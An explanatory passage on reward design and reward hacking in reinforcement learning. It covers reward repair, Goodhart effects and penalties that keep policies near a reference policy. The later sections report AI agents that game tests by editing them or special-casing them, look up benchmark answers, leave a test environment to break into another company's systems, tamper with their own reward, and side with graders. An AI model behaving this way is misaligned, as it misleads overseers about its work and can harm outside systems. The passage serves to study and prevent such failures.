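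When a person's choice contradicts the written reward, the method can either raise the reward of the preferred trajectory or lower that of the other, and it favours lowering. Its training objective adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry fit. One discourages any correction to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and the other discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory in the remaining pairs. Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

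A small example based on one of the paper's proofs shows why this helps:

| Action | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (reference policy) | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 10 |

The agent chooses A, and a person says that B is better. Lowering A's reward below 3 makes the agent try D next, the best action. Raising B's reward above 10 instead would make the agent copy the reference policy and never try D. But if C were truly worth 12, the agent would still stop at D. People prefer D to B, and the written reward already ranks D higher, so their answers would not prompt another correction.

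The paper tests the method on four simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a reward for average traffic speed leads automated cars to block a motorway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway can keep moving fast. In another, a reward for controlling an insulin pump puts the cost of treatment above the patient's health. The other two tasks are setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and watering tomatoes on a grid.

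Over nine repetitions per task, reward repair significantly outperformed each rival method in at least one round on every task except traffic. No rival significantly outperformed it on any task once the comparisons had begun. On the tomato grid, a method that learned the reward from scratch still failed after 1,800 comparisons. It had learned to reward standing on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one square instead of watering the rest.

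A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons instead of people. Each round used 361 comparisons for the grid and for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. At 30 seconds per comparison, a person would need 52 hours to complete one round for the pandemic task. The method failed on the tomato grid when it started from a random reward, so the written reward has to contain some useful information. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

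### Choosing between imagined trajectories

Reward repair has to run unfinished policies to get trajectories for people to compare, which is unacceptable if the environment is a real patient. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method called EARS that avoids this. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first turn a task description and a list of available measurements into a small set of features. For the pandemic, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also write code to compute each feature and estimate its likely range.

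EARS then generates trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature, and asks people to choose between two of them. They might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The two options differ in at most two features, and the algorithm picks a pair about which the rewards that fit the earlier answers disagree most. The answers determine the weights, much as in Shi and Knox's method.

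In one experiment, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the objective. In the rival method, a language model read the same description and wrote the reward directly. The table shows each reward's trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well its ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched the true ranking. A coefficient of 1 is a perfect match.

| Description | Insulin, written directly | Insulin, EARS | Traffic speed, written directly | Traffic speed, EARS |
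|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | – | 0.67 | – |
| Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The insulin objective is to keep the patient healthy. A detailed description of this objective, written by a language model that had seen the true formula, hardly helped the model that wrote the reward directly. One reason may be that the description mentioned a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose without giving its formula. For the traffic objective, which is just the average speed, the detailed description was enough. With the realistic description, EARS also did worse than direct writing on a more complex traffic objective.

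The figures are averages of three runs, and the scores for directly written insulin rewards varied widely. The experiment shows better rankings, but it didn't test whether treatment would improve, because nobody trained a policy on the rewards. No people answered the questions either, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge invented trajectories that may be physically impossible.

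### What people's judgements leave out

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error. If 88% of residents always prefer a quiet delivery robot and 12% always prefer a fast one, the data look the same as if every resident chose quiet 88% of the time. In both cases, the learned reward is about 2 points higher for the quiet robot, and it doesn't show that a minority consistently wants something else. If the designer asks only customers, the data leave out the neighbours' wishes, and more answers from customers won't correct this.

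Random errors can also hurt performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested reward repair on the tomato grid with a less reliable simulated judge. Raising the noise setting by 10% had no effect on performance, but doubling it did harm. With doubled noise, a judge who had been right about a pair 90% of the time is right only 75% of the time.

People can misjudge an agent's behavior when they can't see all of it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to fool its raters by placing its hand between the camera and the object.

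### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Engineers usually test a reward model on judgements held out from its training. This measures its error on behaviour like that in the data, but the agent's behaviour changes as it trains. Suppose one in 10,000 recorded car trips uses the hard shoulder, and the reward model scores that trip 100 points too high and all others exactly right. Its average error is 0.01. If the extra points make the hard shoulder the highest-scoring route, the trained car uses it on every trip, and the average error becomes 100.

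Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the dataset. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on a standard benchmark poorly predicted which reward model would train the better policy.

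*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against an instruction, scored the success above the failure in 85% of pairs. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. These cases made up about a sixth of all failures, so they barely affected the overall figure.

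Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Most of the original failures made little progress and scored low, so the policy gained reward by replacing them with either successes or wrong-drawer failures. An engineer who checked only the model's accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate without significantly changing the rate of wrong-drawer failures.

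The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

### Choosing between written and learned rewards

Learning the reward from people shifts much of the work from the designer to the people who judge the agent's behaviour. An hour of judging may be enough for a simulated robot, but long trajectories that only experts can assess may take weeks. A learned reward is also slower to change, because it usually needs new judgements and more training, whereas a designer can change a weight in a hand-written reward function in a minute.

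Written rewards are also easier to inspect. An engineer can find the crash penalty in a formula, but not in a neural network with millions of parameters. Some of the earlier checks still work on a network, because computing the returns of a crash and a parked car requires only the network's outputs. EARS produces a weighted sum of named features, which is much easier to read. Reward repair keeps the readable formula but adds a network to correct it, so it helps to look at the steps with the largest corrections.

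The two kinds of reward also tend to fail differently. A written reward usually fails because its author forgot something or weighted a term badly, and a reader may notice this before training. A learned reward can fail wherever its data are sparse, which may become apparent only after the agent has reached such a situation. For most physical systems, it therefore makes sense to write the terms that sensors can measure, state firm limits as constraints, and use people's choices to set weights or correct particular errors. A fully learned reward is more appropriate when nobody can write even a roughly useful formula.

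How often the objective will change also matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares systems that build preferences into a prediction model with systems that predict first and apply preferences afterwards. Under the paper's assumptions, keeping the two separate is at least as good for any objective, provided that users can apply their preferences correctly. Building preferences in can be better when this is too demanding. The theory concerns predictions, but the same consideration applies to an insulin controller. If the penalty for a low glucose reading is a separate weight, a hospital can change it and retrain the controller without asking its doctors for new choices, as it would have to if a single network had learned from last year's.

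## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the reward

Training may find behaviour that scores well but does harm, whether people write the reward or an algorithm learns it from their choices. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training only has to reach behaviour on which the proxy and the true objective disagree.

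Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each unit of dirt it collects, and a room holds 10 units. Cleaning the room once earns 10 points, but a robot that keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and collects the same dirt five times earns 50. Ordinary cleaners never do this, so those who collect more dirt leave cleaner rooms. A designer who checked the reward against records of ordinary cleaning would therefore find that it matched cleanliness almost perfectly. The match no longer holds during training, because training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that never occurs in the records.

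This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Their paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often the law applies by pairing true rewards with imperfect proxies in small simulated environments and optimising each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return first rose and then fell.

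### Why the true return can rise before it falls

Suppose the robot can spend up to 4 hours on real cleaning, after which no dirt is left, and up to 8 hours on re-collecting dirt it has dumped. An hour of cleaning adds 2 to both the proxy return and the true return. An hour of re-collecting adds 1 to the proxy return but subtracts 1 from the true return. Training by steepest ascent on the proxy return increases both activities at first, with hours of cleaning growing twice as fast as hours of re-collecting.

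| Stage of training | Hours cleaning | Hours recollecting | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dirt left to clean | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| End | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

While the robot can still clean more, each improvement in the proxy also improves the true return. Once cleaning reaches its limit, only re-collecting the same dirt can raise the proxy further. Karwowski and colleagues give a similar explanation in geometric terms. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy in the direction that increases the proxy until it meets a side, then continues along the boundary, which may lead away from the true objective.

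### When a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies can never cause such a fall. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy return and lower the true return. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is safe only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

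An example adapted from the paper shows why. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. The proxy also gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, the two rewards never rank any two of its eight options in opposite orders. They can still differ when the true values are tied, since cleaning only the attic is truly worth the same as cleaning only the kitchen but has a higher proxy value.

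Now suppose the robot chooses at random, cleaning the attic on 99% of days and nothing on the rest. Its true and proxy returns are both 0.99. Always cleaning the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, so the random policy is worse under the true reward but better under the proxy. A small change in probability has turned a harmless tie into a reversal. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so it changes smoothly with the action probabilities. If two policies tie under one reward but not under the other, a small enough change can therefore always produce such a reversal.

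Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies removes these small changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is safe without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. A designer who uses a reward only to choose among a few finished controllers can therefore tolerate more error in it than one who trains a neural network. But even a short list doesn't make every proxy safe. If the robot earned proxy reward only for the attic, it would score higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small changes in probability remain possible.

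The theorem's standard is very strict. A reversal counts even if the loss is negligible or training would never reach the policies involved. Policies with low proxy return and high true return also count, though they rarely cause trouble. As Skalse and colleagues remark, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Nearly every useful proxy is hackable by this standard, so the designer still needs evidence about how much harm training is likely to cause.

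### Nine faulty proxies and more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provided such evidence by testing nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated tasks. The agent controlled some of the cars in traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right outcomes the wrong weights, some measured the wrong concept, and one covered too small an area. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored each policy on the true reward.

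| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | True return fell | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Weight | No | No |
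| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weight | No | No |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true return fell in five cases, and in four of them the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. One of the four was the average-speed reward from the reward-repair tests, which leads automated cars to block the on-ramp. Cars controlled by small networks still merged, but larger networks stopped them on the ramp, which raised both the average speed and the average commute time. A trial with a small network would not have revealed this problem.

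Forms of capability other than network size also mattered. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, the true return rose at first and then fell with longer training, although the table lists this proxy as harmless. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed about the same. Most proxies were clearly and positively correlated with the true reward, even in trajectories from trained policies that had hacked them.

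The insulin case depends on which objective is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues imagined a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used the same simulator in *Correlated Proxies*, but treated health as the true objective and cost as the faulty proxy.

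They also repeated the traffic and epidemic tasks and added two others, a grid of tomato plants and a language model. In all five of their tasks, unrestricted training on the proxy did serious harm. Karwowski and colleagues found a much lower rate, but they used randomly generated rewards, whereas most of these proxies were chosen because they were known examples of hacking. Neither figure therefore estimates how often a new reward will fail in practice.

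### Keeping the agent close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking relative to an acceptable reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively (correlation $r$) with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for this proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases, such as training on the negative of the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same definition for their reward-repair method and prove that, under certain conditions, the repaired reward is not hackable in this sense.

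The definition leads to a bound on the damage. Let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be the true and proxy returns, expressed as average reward per step, and let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

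Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time policy π spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is zero if both policies take each action in each state equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does.

Suppose the reference robot accidentally dumps dirt on 1% of its steps, and $r$ is 0.8. If a new policy dumps dirt on 2% of steps and otherwise behaves the same way, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01, and the bound rules out harm if the proxy return rises by at least 0.06 standard deviations. If the new policy dumps dirt on half its steps, $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the required rise is almost 3 standard deviations. If the reference policy never dumps dirt, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that does, and the bound offers no protection, because the correlation $r$ is measured only on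 the reference policy's behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A common alternative, used for language models, penalises differences between the actions that the learned policy and the reference policy would choose in the same situation. Small differences can add up over time. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was similar to the reference policy by this measure, but it pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

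The table gives the true return for the best version of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
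| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising changes in visits worked better on all four tasks. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer usually can't do.

In the epidemic results, staying close to a mediocre reference policy limited improvement. The best penalty improved on that policy by 2.0 points, while training on the true reward improved on it by 9.6. In traffic and insulin, the penalty achieved about 85% of the available gain, presumably because good behaviour was closer to what the reference policy already did. A designer can move further in stages by checking the improved policy against real outcomes, adopting it as the new reference policy and training again. The designer must then measure the correlation again, because the new policy visits different states.

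### Training for the worst plausible reward

The bound assumes that the designer knows how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, but the same correlation fits many different true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. A second version of the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the gap to the car ahead.

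They compared both versions with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In the table, 0 is the reference policy's score, and the unit is the standard deviation of the reward under that policy.

| Method | Traffic, true reward | Traffic, worst case | Epidemic, true reward | Epidemic, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16.9 | −19,600 | −1.0 | −5,310,000 |
| Worst-case training | 12.7 | −268 | 1.3 | −63 |
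| Worst case over known features | 16.5 | −11,900 | 3.7 | −682,000 |

The new method optimises worst-case performance, so its very large gains there are unsurprising. The worst-case reward is also constructed and may not resemble anyone's objective. On the true reward, worst-case training lost some performance in the traffic task but did better in the epidemic task, where the earlier method fell below the reference policy.

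The earlier method was weak partly because of its implementation. It estimates $\chi^2$ with a neural network, which Liu and colleagues found had too little training to recognise rare states. More training improved the worst case in both tasks but lowered the true reward in the traffic task to 10.3.

The designer must still choose $r$. Setting it low makes the policy prepare for very unlikely rewards, while setting it high relies too much on the proxy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, since training with 0.3 or 0.4 worked well across a range of conditions in their traffic and tomato tests. The version with known features also outputs the weights of the worst reward, which can help the designer find terms that need checking. In the traffic test, the largest weight was on the gap to the car ahead.

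### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach gives less weight to actions whose value is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators and collects several ratings of each action. The agent then ranks actions by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among the estimators, $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among the raters, and λ, α and β are weights chosen by the designer. With λ = 1, an action worth 8 with a combined uncertainty of 3 scores 2. An action worth 5 with no uncertainty scores 5, so the agent prefers it.

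On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave high proxy reward, this reduced trap visits from about 4,290 with a standard algorithm to 274, a 93.6% drop. The evidence is weak, however. The three raters were programs, and one was designed to give erratic ratings at the traps, so their disagreement marked the places to avoid. Another table in the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size. On a smaller grid, the agent almost never entered the trap, but its average true return was still negative (−4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning).

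Even without the raters, disagreement among the value estimators reduced trap visits on the smaller grid from about 16 per episode to 4. But the method cannot detect a mistake that produces no disagreement. If all the raters judge a room's cleanliness from a photograph, they may confidently approve it despite dirt hidden under a rug.

### Monitoring a training run

The most direct way to detect hacking is to log true outcomes separately from the reward and keep them out of training. For the cleaning robot, a person might inspect a sample of rooms after each round of training. Suppose the log looks like this:

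| Round | Dirt collected per room | Rooms that pass inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 45% |
| 2 | 9 | 80% |
| 3 | 10 | 90% |
| 4 | 31 | 60% |
| 5 | 50 | 20% |

The two measures diverge in round 4. The designer could have set an alarm even without inspections, because a room holds only 10 units of dirt and legitimate cleaning cannot collect 31. An upper limit like this is easy to calculate for many rewards, but an alarm based on it misses any hack that stays below the limit.

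Inspections need a large enough sample. A fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% could easily be chance if inspectors check 20 rooms per round, but almost certainly isn't if they check 400. Inspections also miss outcomes that nobody thought to log or that appear only months later. And if the team trains hundreds of policies and keeps the one with the best inspection results, the inspection becomes another proxy, and a robot might pass it by hiding dirt.

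Watching the highest-scoring runs helps find rare hacks. Suppose a cleaning robot dumps dirt in 5 of 1,000 runs. A random sample of 20 runs has about a 90% chance of missing all five, but the top 20 will include them if dumping earns more reward than ordinary cleaning. This doesn't work for the traffic policies with finer control, whose proxy returns hardly changed as their true returns fell. Harm can also be invisible in a recording, as when the simulated robot scratched a patient's arm with dangerous force.

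If true outcomes are too scarce to log, software can compare each new policy with a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that measured how much the two policies' actions differed. On five sets of 10 to 23 policies, they calculated how often each detector would give a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one set. The best detector on the epidemic policies reached 88% there but only 57% on one of the traffic sets. These detectors can also flag a real improvement as a fault, since both involve unfamiliar actions. If the designer adds a detector's score to the reward, the agent may learn to evade the detector.

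Once outcomes start to fall, the designer can stop training and return to an earlier saved policy, which in the log above is the one from round 3. The designer needs to save and check policies often, because a sudden transition can happen between two checks. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true return. No rule can find the right moment from the proxy return alone, because it keeps rising throughout. Stopping too soon can also give up gains in true return. In about four-fifths of their simulated cases, the true return never fell from its peak, so stopping early could not have improved the result.

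## Rewarding language-model agents with tests, graders and user feedback

Many language models now work as agents that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, and companies train them with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far and the files on the computer, an action is a passage of text or a command, and a trajectory is one attempt at a task. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the attempt. It can come from a *test*, which runs the agent's program on chosen inputs, an *answer checker*, which compares the final answer with a stored one, or a *model grader*, a second language model that scores the attempt against written criteria.

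*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* is training in which a program can check the result. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026). It then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If two of eight attempts pass the test and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below.

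### What a passed test leaves out

Suppose a shop's program applies discounts twice, and the agent has to fix the bug. The test checks that a $100 order with a 10% discount costs $90. The agent can correct the calculation, or it can add a line that returns 90 for this one order. Both versions pass the test and get a reward of 1, so training reinforces them equally.

More tests would catch this shortcut, but an agent may be able to change the tests. Many coding benchmarks run their tests on the files the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls those files. The paper cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. Leading models often passed them anyway, for example by modifying the tests or writing special cases. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes models that searched the web for the answers to benchmark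 questions.

It helps to keep the grader out of the agent's reach and to review what the agent did as well as its score. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every trial for attempts to exploit the scoring, and people checked each finding that was counted. Attempts counted even if they were blocked or the agent later reversed them. Designers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and a system that directs coding agents to search for them.

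Even a test that nobody can tamper with covers only part of the job. Cursor makes a coding tool, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that most coding benchmarks measure whether the code works, while developers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during a session. Real requests also give less detail than benchmark tasks do. In Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' work, the median request has 390 characters and requires 181 changed lines. The public benchmarks in the report's comparison have median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and two of them require only 7 to 10 changed lines.

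Cursor therefore adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Its engineers added some of these terms during training, when new behaviour appeared. At one point, for example, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Another term penalizes effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-m} - 1}{k(1-m)}$$

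Here $x$ is a weighted total of the text, tool calls and turns the agent used, and $k$ and $m$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. The first unit of effort then adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only 0.009, so the agent has good reason to finish easy requests quickly but little reason to abandon a long one.

### Answers that the grader can only half check

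Some graders can verify one answer but not its opposite. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. The grader can check the answer "correct" only by running its own tests, so it also rewards that answer when the program has a bug that those tests miss.

Suppose the tests miss 40% of bugs, and the model finds a valid failing input for 25% of buggy programs. On a buggy program, answering "correct" then earns 0.40 on average and answering "buggy" earns 0.25, so training favours the false answer. "Buggy" earns more if the model's success rate rises above 40% before answering "correct" becomes a habit, which the paper describes as a race. In the experiments, the model's failing inputs became valid more often when a checker had to confirm them, but not when the reward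 was given at random at the model's initial success rate.

Model graders can score qualities that no test measures, such as the clarity of an explanation, but an agent can learn to raise its scores without doing better work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the affected tasks.

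A grader's preferences can also have odd side effects. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT began talking about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward model intended to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality.

### When cheating pays

An agent that can't solve its task can admit failure or cheat. Suppose success and undetected cheating get a reward of 1, while admitted failure and detected cheating get 0. If cheating goes undetected with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q$, which is higher than the reward for admitting failure whenever $q > 0$.

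If the designer subtracts a penalty $P$ for detected cheating, the average reward for cheating becomes $q - (1-q)P$. This is below zero only if

$$P > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

| Chance of escaping detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

A large penalty can deter cheating even when the detector is poor, but it also makes honest work less rewarding, because detectors sometimes flag honest agents. Suppose the penalty is 9 and the detector wrongly flags one honest success in ten. An honest success then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, no more than giving up. With a better detector that misses only a fifth of cheats, a penalty of 0.3 is enough to deter cheating, and an honest success still earns 0.87 on average at the same false-alarm rate.

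Another option is to reward the agent for honestly admitting failure. At $q = 0.2$, a reward of just over 0.2 for this admission removes the advantage of cheating without any penalty. However, an agent with a 15% chance of solving a hard task would then get more reward on average by giving up immediately. *Honesty Is a Race* predicts a similar problem, in which too high a reward for the honest verdict makes the model more likely to give that verdict when it is wrong.

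The necessary penalty also depends on $s$, the agent's chance of succeeding honestly. Cheating is worthwhile only if its expected reward exceeds $s$, so the penalty only needs to exceed $(q-s)/(1-q)$. This threshold is highest for impossible tasks, where $s = 0$. At $q = 0.9$, it is 4 if honest work succeeds half the time, and no penalty is necessary if honest work succeeds more than 90% of the time.

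GRPO makes the problem of impossible tasks worse because it scores each attempt against the group average. Unless cheating is penalized, the model can learn only to cheat from these tasks. If all eight attempts in a group fail honestly, they score the same and the model learns nothing. If one cheats undetected, it scores 0.875 above the average, and the seven honest failures score 0.125 below it.

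*hacktrace* (2026) reports that a small penalty did not always remove the incentive to cheat. During training on coding problems, two detectors scored each attempt for signs of cheating, and the researchers subtracted a penalty based on that score. At a low weight, a cheating attempt that passed its tests still received a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best option on problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass. At a weight of 10, cheating fell to 0.3% of attempts with one detector and 1.2% with the other, but the second detector's penalty also took 2 points off honest attempts.

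### The scoring of OpenAI's July test

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers, as Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. Brad Knox, who co-wrote the sanity checks for driving rewards, examined how the test was scored with two co-authors. According to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which cites Fortune, they found that an agent without an answer received the same failing mark whether it admitted it had none or the grader caught it cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

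According to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks were practically impossible and that no model had ever answered any of them correctly. Honest work could earn no reward on these tasks, which strengthened the incentive to cheat.

However, an evaluation doesn't normally update the model, so the agents must have acquired the tendency to cheat during training. Mint describes an earlier training run in which an agent had to recreate a software library. It copied the hidden reference program instead and received the reward because the output was correct. The newsletter EHO Musings quotes OpenAI's finding that the grader used in July did not check whether agents had solved the tasks properly. The agents had tried to satisfy a check that did not exist, which suggests that their expectations about grading influenced their behavior more than the actual rules did.

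### How far the habit spreads

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how flawed training tasks affect a model's wider behaviour. Its researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments. Models had exploited some of these in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the rest exploitable. The researchers then put the trained model into simulated situations, where another language model made up the results of the trained model's commands.

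The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and would give dangerous advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

The blog Astral Codex Ten reports, however, that the model did no worse than an ordinary Claude on tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could reverse these refusals by telling the model that it would be graded and making the grader visible. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found a similar pattern in two open models trained on exploitable coding tasks. Both cheated reliably in training, but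 the habit spread only partially to new kinds of task, such as a chess match against a strong program.

This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary conversation, but less so for agents at work, because a job with a test suite, a deadline and a reviewer looks a lot like a graded task. The study also used a high concentration of bad environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do. But bad environments aren't rare. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

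### Models that side with the grader

An agent can exploit a test through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any idea of who is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a broader tendency they call *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after seeing a stray block of data that indicated a grader rewarded even numbers.

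To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For the first copy, the documents implied that graders reward one coding style and that users prefer another. For the second copy, they reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style:

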